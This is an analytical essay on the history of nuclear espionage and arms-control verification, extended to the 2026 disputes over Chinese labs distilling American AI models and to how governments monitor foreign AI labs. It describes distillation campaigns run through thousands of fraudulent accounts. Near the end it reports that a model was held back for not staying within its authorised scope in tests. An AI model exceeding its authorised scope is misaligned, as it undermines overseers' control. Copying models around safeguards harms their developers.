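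The condition for war also assumes that B will hand over the whole stake to avoid an attack. Stalin was careful not to provoke a war before 1949, but he tightened his control of Eastern Europe instead of giving it up. If B conceded 0.8 of the stake a year, A would attack at any λ above 0.009. The forecast alone could explain American restraint only if Truman's advisers thought a Soviet bomb was even more remote than in the original example.

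### Did the theft make war less likely?

Some of the spies may have thought they were preventing a war. A 1994 article from the Federation of American Scientists suggests that they may have wanted to create a balance of terror quickly, so that the West could not exploit its atomic monopoly or launch a preventive war.

The model supports this idea only if the theft goes undetected. There is no war once both sides have the weapon, so undetected theft shortens the dangerous period in which only one side has it, from 33 years to 10 on average in the example. But if A learns of the theft before B finishes, it attacks. The Soviet spies at Los Alamos kept their secret long enough. American codebreakers deciphered the wartime Soviet message that pointed to Fuchs only around the time of the Soviet test, and British police arrested him in February 1950, according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus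 Fuchs*.

By then the exposure led the United States to arm rather than go to war. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue on 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed his confession. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the case may have affected that decision and definitely influenced his second directive on the weapon. Also on 31 January, Truman asked for a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet bomb. The resulting policy paper, NSC-68, called for massive military spending. Stalin had kept the Soviet test secret to avoid provoking such a buildup.

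Ending the American nuclear monopoly early probably did little to prevent war. The Federation of American Scientists article itself concludes that the West was not inclined to use its advantage for an attack. If the theft saved the Soviets one or two years, it shortened the monopoly by that much, but the United States had not attacked in the previous four years. Without the Soviet test, the United States would also have had less reason to rearm.

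According to Burr, the bomb also encouraged Stalin to support Kim Il-sung's plan to invade South Korea. The invasion came in June 1950 and began a war in which American and Chinese troops fought each other. In the model, B's new strength leads to a peaceful revision of the division, but the model has only two states and no allies through whom they might fight. Stalin had other grounds for confidence, including the communist victory in China in October 1949. Still, if the Soviet test had come a year or two later, he would have had to answer Kim without a bomb.

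## Agreed watching in US-Soviet arms control

Twelve years after the Soviet Union shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2, the Soviet and US governments agreed to let each other watch from above. On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, the first results of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, restricted defences against long-range missiles. The *Interim Agreement* on strategic offensive arms (1972) froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

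### The rules of 1972

Both agreements contain the same three rules. Each side uses its own "national technical means of verification", meaning its satellites, radars and listening posts, to check that the other is complying. Each promises "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party" and "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification".

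The rules protected only watching that was consistent with international law, so they covered satellites in orbit but not spy planes over the other side's territory. They also did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue. The American delegation still worried about new covers, and six days before the signing it stressed that the rules applied to submarines in harbour or being fitted out.

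The agreements sent disputes to a new Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both sides could ask about ambiguous activity. According to the physicists Garwin and Sagdeev, the ABM Treaty set the precedent of accepting national technical means and banning interference with them. Because the agreements also banned concealment, a side that saw camouflage going up over a silo could object without having to prove what was underneath.

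### What satellites could count

Satellites were good at counting large objects that took a long time to build. The negotiators therefore limited silos and submarine launch tubes rather than the missiles inside them, as the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. When the two countries signed, the United States had 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and by American estimates the Soviet Union had 1,618, including those under construction.

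Mobile launchers were much harder to count. The United States wanted to ban them for this reason, but the Soviet Union refused, so the Interim Agreement left them out.

Satellites also could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, counted weapons by type. If either side had ever tested a missile with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher. New launchers for such missiles had to look different from other launchers. The Soviet Union also agreed to alter 31 tanker aircraft so that photographs would show they could not work as bombers.

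Satellite photographs sometimes revealed a building but not its purpose. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward. In the early 1980s the United States found the Soviet Union building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Moscow replied that it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed. Steven Miller (1985) wrote in *SALT Shakers* that even American supporters of arms control doubted this, because the building looked like existing Soviet early-warning stations. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

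### The dispute over encrypted test signals

The United States and the Soviet Union learned about each other's missiles by intercepting telemetry, the performance data a missile radios to engineers on the ground during a test flight. SALT II made telemetry more important because it allowed each side only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of the warheads and equipment it could deliver) differed from an existing type by more than 5 percent, and photographs could not show throw-weight.

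Measuring a Soviet missile took time even when its telemetry was unencrypted. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a paper by a critic of the talks, notes that the Soviet SS-19 missile first flew in early 1973, but that American analysts were not confident of its size and throw-weight until early 1975. The Soviet Union had not yet encrypted its telemetry on a large scale, and the United States still had its listening posts in Iran.

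The two sides reached a compromise on encryption in December 1978. SALT II let each side encrypt its telemetry except "whenever such denial impedes verification". General Edward Rowny, who had represented the American military chiefs at the talks and opposed the treaty, called the compromise a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. Miller writes that the wording was vague because both sides wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and because a more exact rule would have forced the United States to reveal what it could intercept.

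From 1981 the Soviet Union encrypted much more of its missile test data. *Violating SALT*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wanted a tougher American response, put the encrypted share for one missile, the SS-25, at more than 90 percent. Washington said the SS-25 was a second new type and therefore illegal, while Moscow said it was a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The United States had relatively poor data on the SS-13, so even a perfect measurement of the SS-25 might not have settled the argument.

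Moscow asked Washington to be more specific about which encryption it objected to. A full answer would have shown Soviet engineers which signals mattered to American analysts, much as the photograph of Pokhran may have shown India what to hide. Moscow also refused to discuss SALT II matters in the Commission, because the United States had signed but never ratified the treaty. The Commission had worked better in the mid-1970s, when American analysts thought they saw illegal new silos. The Soviet Union supplied information showing that the structures held no missiles, which satisfied the United States.

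President Reagan reported the Soviet encryption of missile-test telemetry to Congress as a violation in January 1984. He kept to SALT II's limits in 1985 but abandoned them in 1986. The START treaty of 1991 settled the problem by banning most encryption of telemetry and requiring each side to give the other recordings of its missile tests. The United States no longer had to say which signals it needed, because it received nearly all of them.

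### Why later treaties added inspections

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles were small and were carried on vehicles that could move at night. Because the ban was complete, a few hidden missiles would also matter more than they would under a limit of a hundred.

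At first the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. American officials then realised Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, where they might learn about stealth aircraft, radar and industrial methods. Critics in Washington called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it could have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections at all, according to Coe and Vaynman.

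The hardest case was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it did not. The missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through the missile's container. It showed whether a banned missile was leaving and very little else. The Soviet Union later complained that the scanner's images were a few centimetres larger than the two sides had agreed.

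Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what inspectors would find. In August 1986 the head of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, warned the Politburo that inspections of Soviet troops in Europe would expose their disorganisation. The politicians overruled him. Shevardnadze later wrote that the resistance to inspections had mostly been meant to hide the military's "weaknesses and inadequacies", not to gain a strategic advantage.

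START and its 2010 successor, New START, also used inspectors to check the number of warheads on missiles. The inspected side could cover the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

### What remains after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The two sides regularly exchanged data, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. They stopped the inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine attack them with drones. Both sides then stopped exchanging data.

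New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Putin had offered the previous September to keep to its numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the offer did not include inspections. Each side can still use its own satellites, radars and listening posts to count silos, submarines and bombers, but it cannot check how many warheads are on the other's missiles. Both have missiles that could carry more than they do. The treaty had repeated the 1972 rules against interference and concealment, and these lapsed with it.

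### Why an agreement to watch is hard to reach

Coe and Vaynman ask why arms control is so rare when it would save both sides money. A state can let its rival look around to prove that it is keeping a promise not to arm. But an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

In their model, state B can arm and state A watches it. Each year has four steps:

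1. A either takes a costly action against B, such as an attack or a programme of counter-arming, or offers B a division of the stake.
2. B decides whether to admit inspectors, and accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leads to war.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend money on arming in secret. The attempt has a fixed chance of success. Once it succeeds, everyone knows, and A has to offer B more from then on.
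4. If B tried to arm, A may receive a report of it. The chance is higher if B has admitted inspectors. A never receives a false alarm.

Inspectors may also raise A's payoff from war and lower B's. In a deal, A gives B a larger share each year, and B does not arm. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends.

These illustrative figures do not come from the article, but the results follow from its formulas. As in earlier examples, the two states divide a stake of 1 every year, and the whole stream is worth 10. War now is worth 5.5 to A and 3 to B. Trying to arm costs B 0.1 a year and succeeds with probability 0.2, and an armed B can expect 8. Without a deal, B would keep trying to arm and peace would be worth at most 4.9 to A, so A attacks.

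A deal would save the 1.5 that war destroys. A must get at least 5.5 from it, which leaves at most 4.5 for B. Keeping the deal for another year is worth 4.05 to B today. Suppose A has only satellites, which detect cheating with probability 0.2. If B tries to arm, it has a 0.2 chance of succeeding and getting 8, a 0.16 chance of failing, being caught and getting 3, and a 0.64 chance of failing unnoticed and keeping the deal. After costs, trying to arm is worth 4.36 to B today, more than the 4.05 from keeping the deal, so B cheats. B would keep the deal only if the probability of detection were at least 0.49.

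Suppose B admits inspectors, and every 0.1 they add to the chance of catching B also shifts 0.1 of war payoff from B to A. Attacking becomes more attractive to A, so A needs more from the deal, which leaves less for B. B could also expel the inspectors and start arming, which is worth 3.50 to it.

| Chance of catching B | Value to B of keeping the deal | Value to B of cheating in secret | Value to B of expelling inspectors and arming | Result |
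|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (satellites only) | 4.05 | 4.36 | Does not arise | B cheats |
| 0.4 | 3.87 | 4.00 | 3.50 | B cheats |
| 0.6 | 3.69 | 3.64 | 3.50 | Deal holds |
| 0.8 | 3.51 | 3.28 | 3.50 | Deal holds |
| 1 (perfect) | 3.33 | 2.92 | 3.50 | B expels the inspectors |

The deal works only if the chance of catching B is between about 0.55 and 0.81. Under perfect inspection, war is worth 6.3 to A, so if A offered B enough for B to keep the inspectors, A would do better to break the deal and attack.

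If inspectors gave away twice as much of military value, no level of inspection would work, because stopping secret cheating would take a chance of at least 0.64 and B would be safe only up to 0.51. If they gave away nothing of military value, any chance of 0.49 or more would work. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off, some imperfect level of inspection always makes a deal possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

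The range of inspection that can detect weapons without endangering the inspected state depends on the weapon and the state. Weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian technology take more intrusive inspection to detect, a problem that also applies to monitoring AI development. Inspection is more dangerous for a state that keeps other secrets in the same places, as Saddam Hussein did in his palaces.

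### The evidence from past arms talks

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the arms talks between the world wars, on Iraq and on the Cold War. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any new one. The powers reached no agreement on armies or aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military planes and conscripts could quickly fill new units. France wanted inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how few weapons it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The British feared France would then stop believing in their promise to defend it.

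In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, to be checked by inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected it, and American officials privately did not want Soviet inspectors in their factories either. By 1972 satellites could do enough of the checking, and the two countries agreed to limit launchers. In the model, this is like raising the chance of catching B with satellites alone to more than 0.49. But the Soviet Union had another reason to refuse in 1964, since a freeze would have kept its forces smaller than the American ones.

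The INF talks are better evidence because the same two states rejected inspections and then accepted them within a few years. The main change in the proposed monitoring was that it would reveal less.

Coe and Vaynman cite a study by Gregory Koblentz (2018) that found no evidence that Saddam kept his rivals uncertain in order to deter Iran. They argue that if inspections had not endangered his security, he would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive ones. Their theory also helps explain why the 2015 nuclear agreement gave inspectors good access to Iran's nuclear plants but not to its military bases.

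The three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so Coe and Vaynman infer that the trade-off caused a substantial part of all failures to control arms. That is plausible. Their cases show that the trade-off mattered in some important negotiations, but they don't show how often it was decisive. The model also leaves out false alarms and arguments over ambiguous evidence, which caused much of the harm in the encryption dispute. Coe and Vaynman accept that false alarms would make deals harder to sustain.

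### Did the superpowers accept watching only because neither could win by striking first?

By 1972 both countries had nuclear missiles on submarines, which satellites could not track under water, so even a perfect map of the other side's silos would not have protected either from retaliation. The superpowers may therefore have tolerated satellites only because the pictures were no use for a disarming attack, in which case states without missile submarines can learn little from their example.

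The history partly supports this. In 1963, when Soviet missile forces were much weaker, a secret paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency identified the main Soviet objection to inspections as military, since inspectors might find more targets and make it easier for the United States to destroy Soviet weapons before launch. In the model, secure forces reduce what A gains by watching, which widens the band in which a deal works. Iran had no such forces in 2025, and the theory would predict its reluctance to admit inspectors after the bombing.

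But secure forces cannot be the whole explanation. Both superpowers had them throughout the 1980s, yet they failed to agree on INF inspections in 1983 and succeeded in 1987. Russia also had them in 2023, when Putin objected to letting inspectors into its bases. A submarine force protects a state against a disarming strike, but it does not stop inspectors from learning how the state's radars work or how badly its army is organised. States without secure forces have also accepted being watched, as they did under the naval treaties. The battleships those treaties limited were vulnerable to attack, but counting them in the shipyard did not make them much easier to sink.

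The agreements of 1972 also helped keep retaliation certain. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, which made it harder for either side to strike first and then shoot down the few missiles that survived. The United States withdrew from it in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Eight years later, the United States and Russia still included the rules on national technical means in New START.

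## Theft from AI laboratories

The main dispute between the United States and China over spying on AI is about taking technology. Since early 2026, American companies and government agencies have accused Chinese firms of copying the abilities of American AI models to improve their own. If they are right, the closest precedent is the Soviet theft of the atomic bomb design, which helped the Soviet Union catch up by using American work. The satellites protected by the 1972 arms treaties are a weaker comparison, because they could photograph a missile silo without taking anything from it.

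### What a thief can take

The most complete theft would be of an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Producing them takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Anyone who copied a leading model's weights could run it at once without paying for the training, and could retrain it to remove its safeguards. They would still need chips to run it for many users, and they would learn little about how to build a better model.

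Code and methods are more useful for building the next model. They include training software, designs for linking thousands of chips and records of which experiments failed. To use them, a rival needs its own chips, data and engineers. An employee can remember much of this knowledge, as Klaus Fuchs did at Los Alamos.

In the clearest criminal case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Prosecutors said he took thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was setting up a company in China. The verdict does not establish that anyone in China built something with the material.

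A thief can also copy a model's behaviour through distillation, which means putting many questions to a strong model and training a weaker one on the answers. This needs no break-in, but it transfers only selected skills. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents and found that the practice had spread from research into industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

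### The accusations of 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' abilities, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and does not sell access to them in China, gave the most detailed account. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

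On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memorandum about foreign campaigns to distil American models. He wrote that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He also promised to share information with companies and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable, according to Fudan University's summary. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

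In a joint advisory published on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from American models since late 2024. MeriTalk reported that the targets included Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They did not say that the government had ordered it.

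Two days later Anthropic published much larger figures. The table compares them with the company's earlier ones, including those in a June letter to two senators, described in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The new figures come from ThePrint, Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

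| Accused laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million | Not given |

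The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total. All the figures come from Anthropic, which has the server records but also competes with the firms it accuses and has long supported limits on selling them chips. The American agencies reached similar conclusions, but outsiders cannot check the evidence behind either account.

Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own. If so, the copying also sent information back to the United States. According to The Free Press Journal, a user whom Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military asked, in one of the forwarded questions, whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Other forwarded questions exposed material from a Chinese police system and login details for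 a Russian government database. In February, Anthropic said it had detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

### Is distillation theft?

People disagree about whether distillation through paid access counts as theft. Developers everywhere use the technique, and Anthropic calls it legitimate when a company distils its own models. In its report on the Chinese documents, Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, so a customer who does this may be breaking a contract. Using false identities to get around a ban on Chinese customers is a stronger ground for complaint, but it still differs from copying a secret file, because the developer sends out every answer itself and usually gets paid for it.

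In July, American trade officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against real theft but made no firm commitments, according to an American official. In September, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to CNN.

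China is also protecting its own models. Its commerce ministry has proposed export controls on the weights and source code of some advanced systems, including models trained on sensitive data that have at least 2 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The proposal exempts open-source technology. Many Chinese companies publish their weights, so American rivals can often download them and have less need to steal than Chinese companies do.

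### How much does copying close the gap?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The Straits Times reported that Chinese developers narrowed the gap significantly in the summer of 2026. These comparisons rely on test scores, and a distilled model may do better on tests than on unfamiliar work.

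American officials think distillation explains most of the catching up. An official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed. The September advisory described it as the core of the Chinese companies' development, not merely a supplement, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, telling Reuters that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. Moonshot has attributed the success of its Kimi K3 model to changes in the model's design.

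DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. If each exchange with Claude produced 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would come to about 0.1 percent of that, and Alibaba's 151 million to about 1 percent. These small shares do not settle the argument, because developers use distilled answers late in training to teach particular skills, and a small amount can have a large effect at that stage. The model that the Shanghai researchers trained on o1's answers outscored o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, on an American mathematics contest. That is good evidence that one skill can be transferred with little copied text, but it does not show that a whole model's abilities can be.

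Events in November 2026 offer a rough test of how much distillation helped Chinese companies, because American companies had by then made it harder. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model that month and did not. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another unnamed source told Reuters that Moonshot had switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026). These reports suggest that distillation saved these companies something like months rather than years. But they rest on a few anonymous sources, and Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, claiming that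 a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

Distillation alone cannot put the copier ahead, since it can only copy skills that another model already has. A fast copier can stay close, however. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, though it still had to train its own model on the answers. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A leader can also keep its best systems away from the public. In Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, the only case involving Fable or Mythos, the company's most powerful types of model, was a distillation campaign.

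Stealing a model's weights would be different, because the thief would get everything the model could do, including abilities its owner had never offered for sale. None of the American accusations described here involves stolen weights. But Google's threat analysts reported in September that hackers were increasingly targeting AI companies' models and source code, according to CNN.

### What a shorter lead does to the leader

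As with the Soviet bomb, theft gives a leader a reason to use its advantage before it disappears. An AI leader can do this in ways far less destructive than war, such as cutting off sales, restricting chips or imposing sanctions. These measures work best while the rival still depends on the leader's technology.

On 19 November 2026, a US rule took effect that requires licences for Chinese companies to rent large amounts of advanced American computing power abroad. The limit is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to iXBT. Moonshot, which rents most of its computing power, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. The rule could delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 into 2027.

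Anthropic cites distillation as a reason for export controls on advanced chips. It argues that foreign laboratories can make the controls look useless by copying American models, even though their progress depends on that copying, and that large-scale copying also requires advanced chips. But a shortage of chips makes copying more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team with little computing power could ask an American model a difficult question once and reuse the answer in training. The controls therefore give foreign laboratories more reason to copy, which gives the United States more reason to tighten the controls.

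Theft can also reduce the leader's reason to invest. Suppose that a new model costs the leader 5 and earns 1 for every month that no rival can match it. With a lead of seven months the leader gains 2, so it builds the model. If distillation cuts the lead to four months, the leader would lose 1 by building. It might instead build the model but use it only for its own work. If that earned 0.8 a month for the full seven months, the leader would gain 0.6. Rivals would then have nothing to distil, and outsiders would know less about what the leader had built.

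A leader that fears being overtaken may keep building even with a shorter lead. If it would lose 4 by letting the rival get ahead and only 1 by building a new model, building is the better choice. A company that cares only about profit is more likely to cut back, while a government that treats AI as a matter of national security is more likely to pay for the next model anyway.

### Where the comparison with the bomb fails

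A country needs chips, electricity and engineers to benefit from a stolen model, just as the Soviet Union needed uranium to make use of a bomb design. The November delays suggest that Chinese companies are short of both chips and good training data. If so, stopping theft would slow them less than the apparent value of the theft suggests, because the chip shortage would hold them back either way. More chips would help them even if they could not copy anything.

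AI models also lose value faster than weapon designs. The implosion design was still useful to the Soviet Union years after Fuchs passed it on. If the best AI models improve substantially every few months, a stolen one will soon be out of date, and the thief will have to steal again or learn to build its own models.

The largest gap in the argument is that nobody has shown how a lead in AI changes the chance of winning a war. Preventive war makes sense only if the shift in power exceeds both sides' combined costs of war, and a government cannot tell from a seven-month lag in test scores whether matching the leader's AI would shift power by that much.

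Those who want Washington to act quickly reply that a small lead could soon matter much more. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that distillation lets Chinese developers lock in each American gain just as AI may begin to speed up AI research (CNAS 2026). MiniMax says that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If AI does speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking, and a theft that removed it would be worth far more. This is a forecast, and MiniMax's statement shows little about how much faster the work went.

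A more direct military concern is that copied abilities could end up in Chinese military and intelligence systems. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, bases its case for government action on preventing this. The question about the Chengdu cameras is a small example, in which someone probably connected to the military was using a Chinese chatbot for surveillance. This falls short of showing that AI would help China win a war.

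### Why states tolerate some spying

Governments often know about a rival's spying and do nothing. In *Spies in a Barrel* (2024), bin Oslan and Johnson explain this with a model of two states. Each state has an intelligence officer who spies on the other state and a leader who responds to the other state's spying. In each period, each officer chooses a level of spying from 0 to 1. This level is also the officer's gain, the other state's loss, and the probability that the other state's leader discovers the spying.

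A leader who discovers spying can stop it, which ends the game and with it both good relations and his own state's spying. Or he can let it continue and keep the benefit of good relations, such as trade. If α is the value of that benefit and δ is the weight on the next period, the most spying he will tolerate is:

x* = α(1 − δ) / [δ(1 − α)]

Suppose α is 0.4 and δ is 0.6, which makes the threshold 0.44. An officer who spies exactly that much in every period gets a total of 1.11. Spying as much as possible gets the officer 1 immediately, but the other leader is certain to discover and stop it. The officer therefore does better by spying only up to the threshold, and the spying continues with both governments' knowledge. bin Oslan and Johnson call this an "Open Secrets" equilibrium.

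If α falls to 0.3, the leader will tolerate only 0.29, and restraint is worth 0.71 to the officer. The officer does better by taking everything at once, and relations break down. Such arrangements hold only if δ is no greater than α/(1 − α), so states that gain more from each other tolerate more spying. In the example with an α of 0.4, restraint breaks down if leaders suffer a penalty of more than 0.04 whenever the public learns that their own spies have been caught. It also breaks down if one state punishes every spy it catches and this lowers each side's payoff by more than 0.07, because the punishment makes good relations worth less to the leader.

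In the model, patient governments also find restraint harder, because they care more about the losses that spying will cause later. This result depends on the odd assumption that a leader receives the benefit of good relations only in periods when he catches a spy and lets the matter pass. Real trade continues whether or not anyone catches a spy. If the leader received this benefit, α, in every period of good relations, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.44 to 0.67, and greater patience would make restraint easier once δ was above 0.5.

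bin Oslan and Johnson apply the model to Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who targeted American aviation companies. In 2021 he became the first such officer to be extradited to the United States and convicted of espionage there. They suggest that he was too greedy and too careless for Washington to ignore, but that trade with China was worth too much for his case to change the wider relationship.

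### Have the distillation campaigns crossed the threshold?

The model fits distillation in one respect, in that its officers act on their own account and their state's leader cannot control them. Chinese AI companies have commercial reasons to copy American models whatever Beijing wants, and the American agencies claimed only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying.

Washington's behaviour through most of 2026 looks like toleration. Collins reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (2026) that the White House held back from putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions with China ahead of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. The complaint concerned DeepSeek's help to the Chinese military, not distillation. In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote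 that if covert distillation on an industrial scale became theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". By the middle of October the government had listed no company over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Z.AI was already on the list, but Washington had added it in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military.

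Bessent's statement comes close to announcing a threshold, but he gave no number of accounts or exchanges, so the companies could not tell whether they had crossed it. The warnings do not seem to have reduced the copying. Anthropic's figures for the summer are about ten times those it published in February. Part of the increase may come from better detection, and part from companies taking as much as they can before they lose access, as the model predicts when relations look likely to end.

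The timing of the accusations suggests that officials may also have wanted leverage in negotiations with China. The April memorandum came a month before President Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The September advisory came shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, and the new chip restrictions were announced two days before a summit in Shenzhen. A desire for leverage would explain why officials publicised the copying but did little to punish it. The model does not allow for this response, because its leaders can only stop all spying or ignore it.

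A week after the memorandum, Tom Uren doubted that the American plan would frighten Chinese laboratories (Uren (2026), *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). The rule of 19 November hurt them much more, but it restricts rented chips, so it would have affected them even if they had never copied an American model. Chinese developers do seem to think there are limits on copying. In the months before the Shenzhen summit, some of them asked Beijing's industry regulator how far they could go in collecting the output of foreign models, according to a person who spoke to Reuters.

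## Watching foreign AI laboratories

A government that wants to know how far a rival's AI has advanced can start with the AI models the rival's companies sell. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in the Slovenian newspaper Delo's article *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Foreign analysts can test these models and score their answers. The scores cover only the models a developer has released, and its unreleased models may be much more capable.

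### What outsiders can see

Hardware is the most visible part of an AI laboratory. Training a leading model takes a data centre full of specialised chips, and satellites can photograph the building, its power lines and its cooling plant. A foreign government can use the pictures to make a rough estimate of how many chips the site can run. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a site that draws 900 megawatts can run at most 600,000 chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that satellites could easily observe even a government AI project in the American desert. Few companies can make the chips, so sales and shipping records provide a second check.

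Satellites cannot show what the chips are doing. The same chips can answer customers' questions, train a new model or run experiments, just as Iran's centrifuges could make fuel for a power station or for a bomb. Satellites also cannot show how good a laboratory's methods are. If a laboratory learns to train a model with half as many chips as a rival needs, its 300,000 chips will do the work of the rival's 600,000, but an observer who only counts chips will think the laboratory is far behind.

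Unreleased models are hidden too. In September 2026 OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations and, according to Axios, kept its full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. China may also hold models back, as Delo reports that the government has sent officials from two agencies into laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. Such limits may be good for safety, but they make a country's best released model a poorer guide to its best model.

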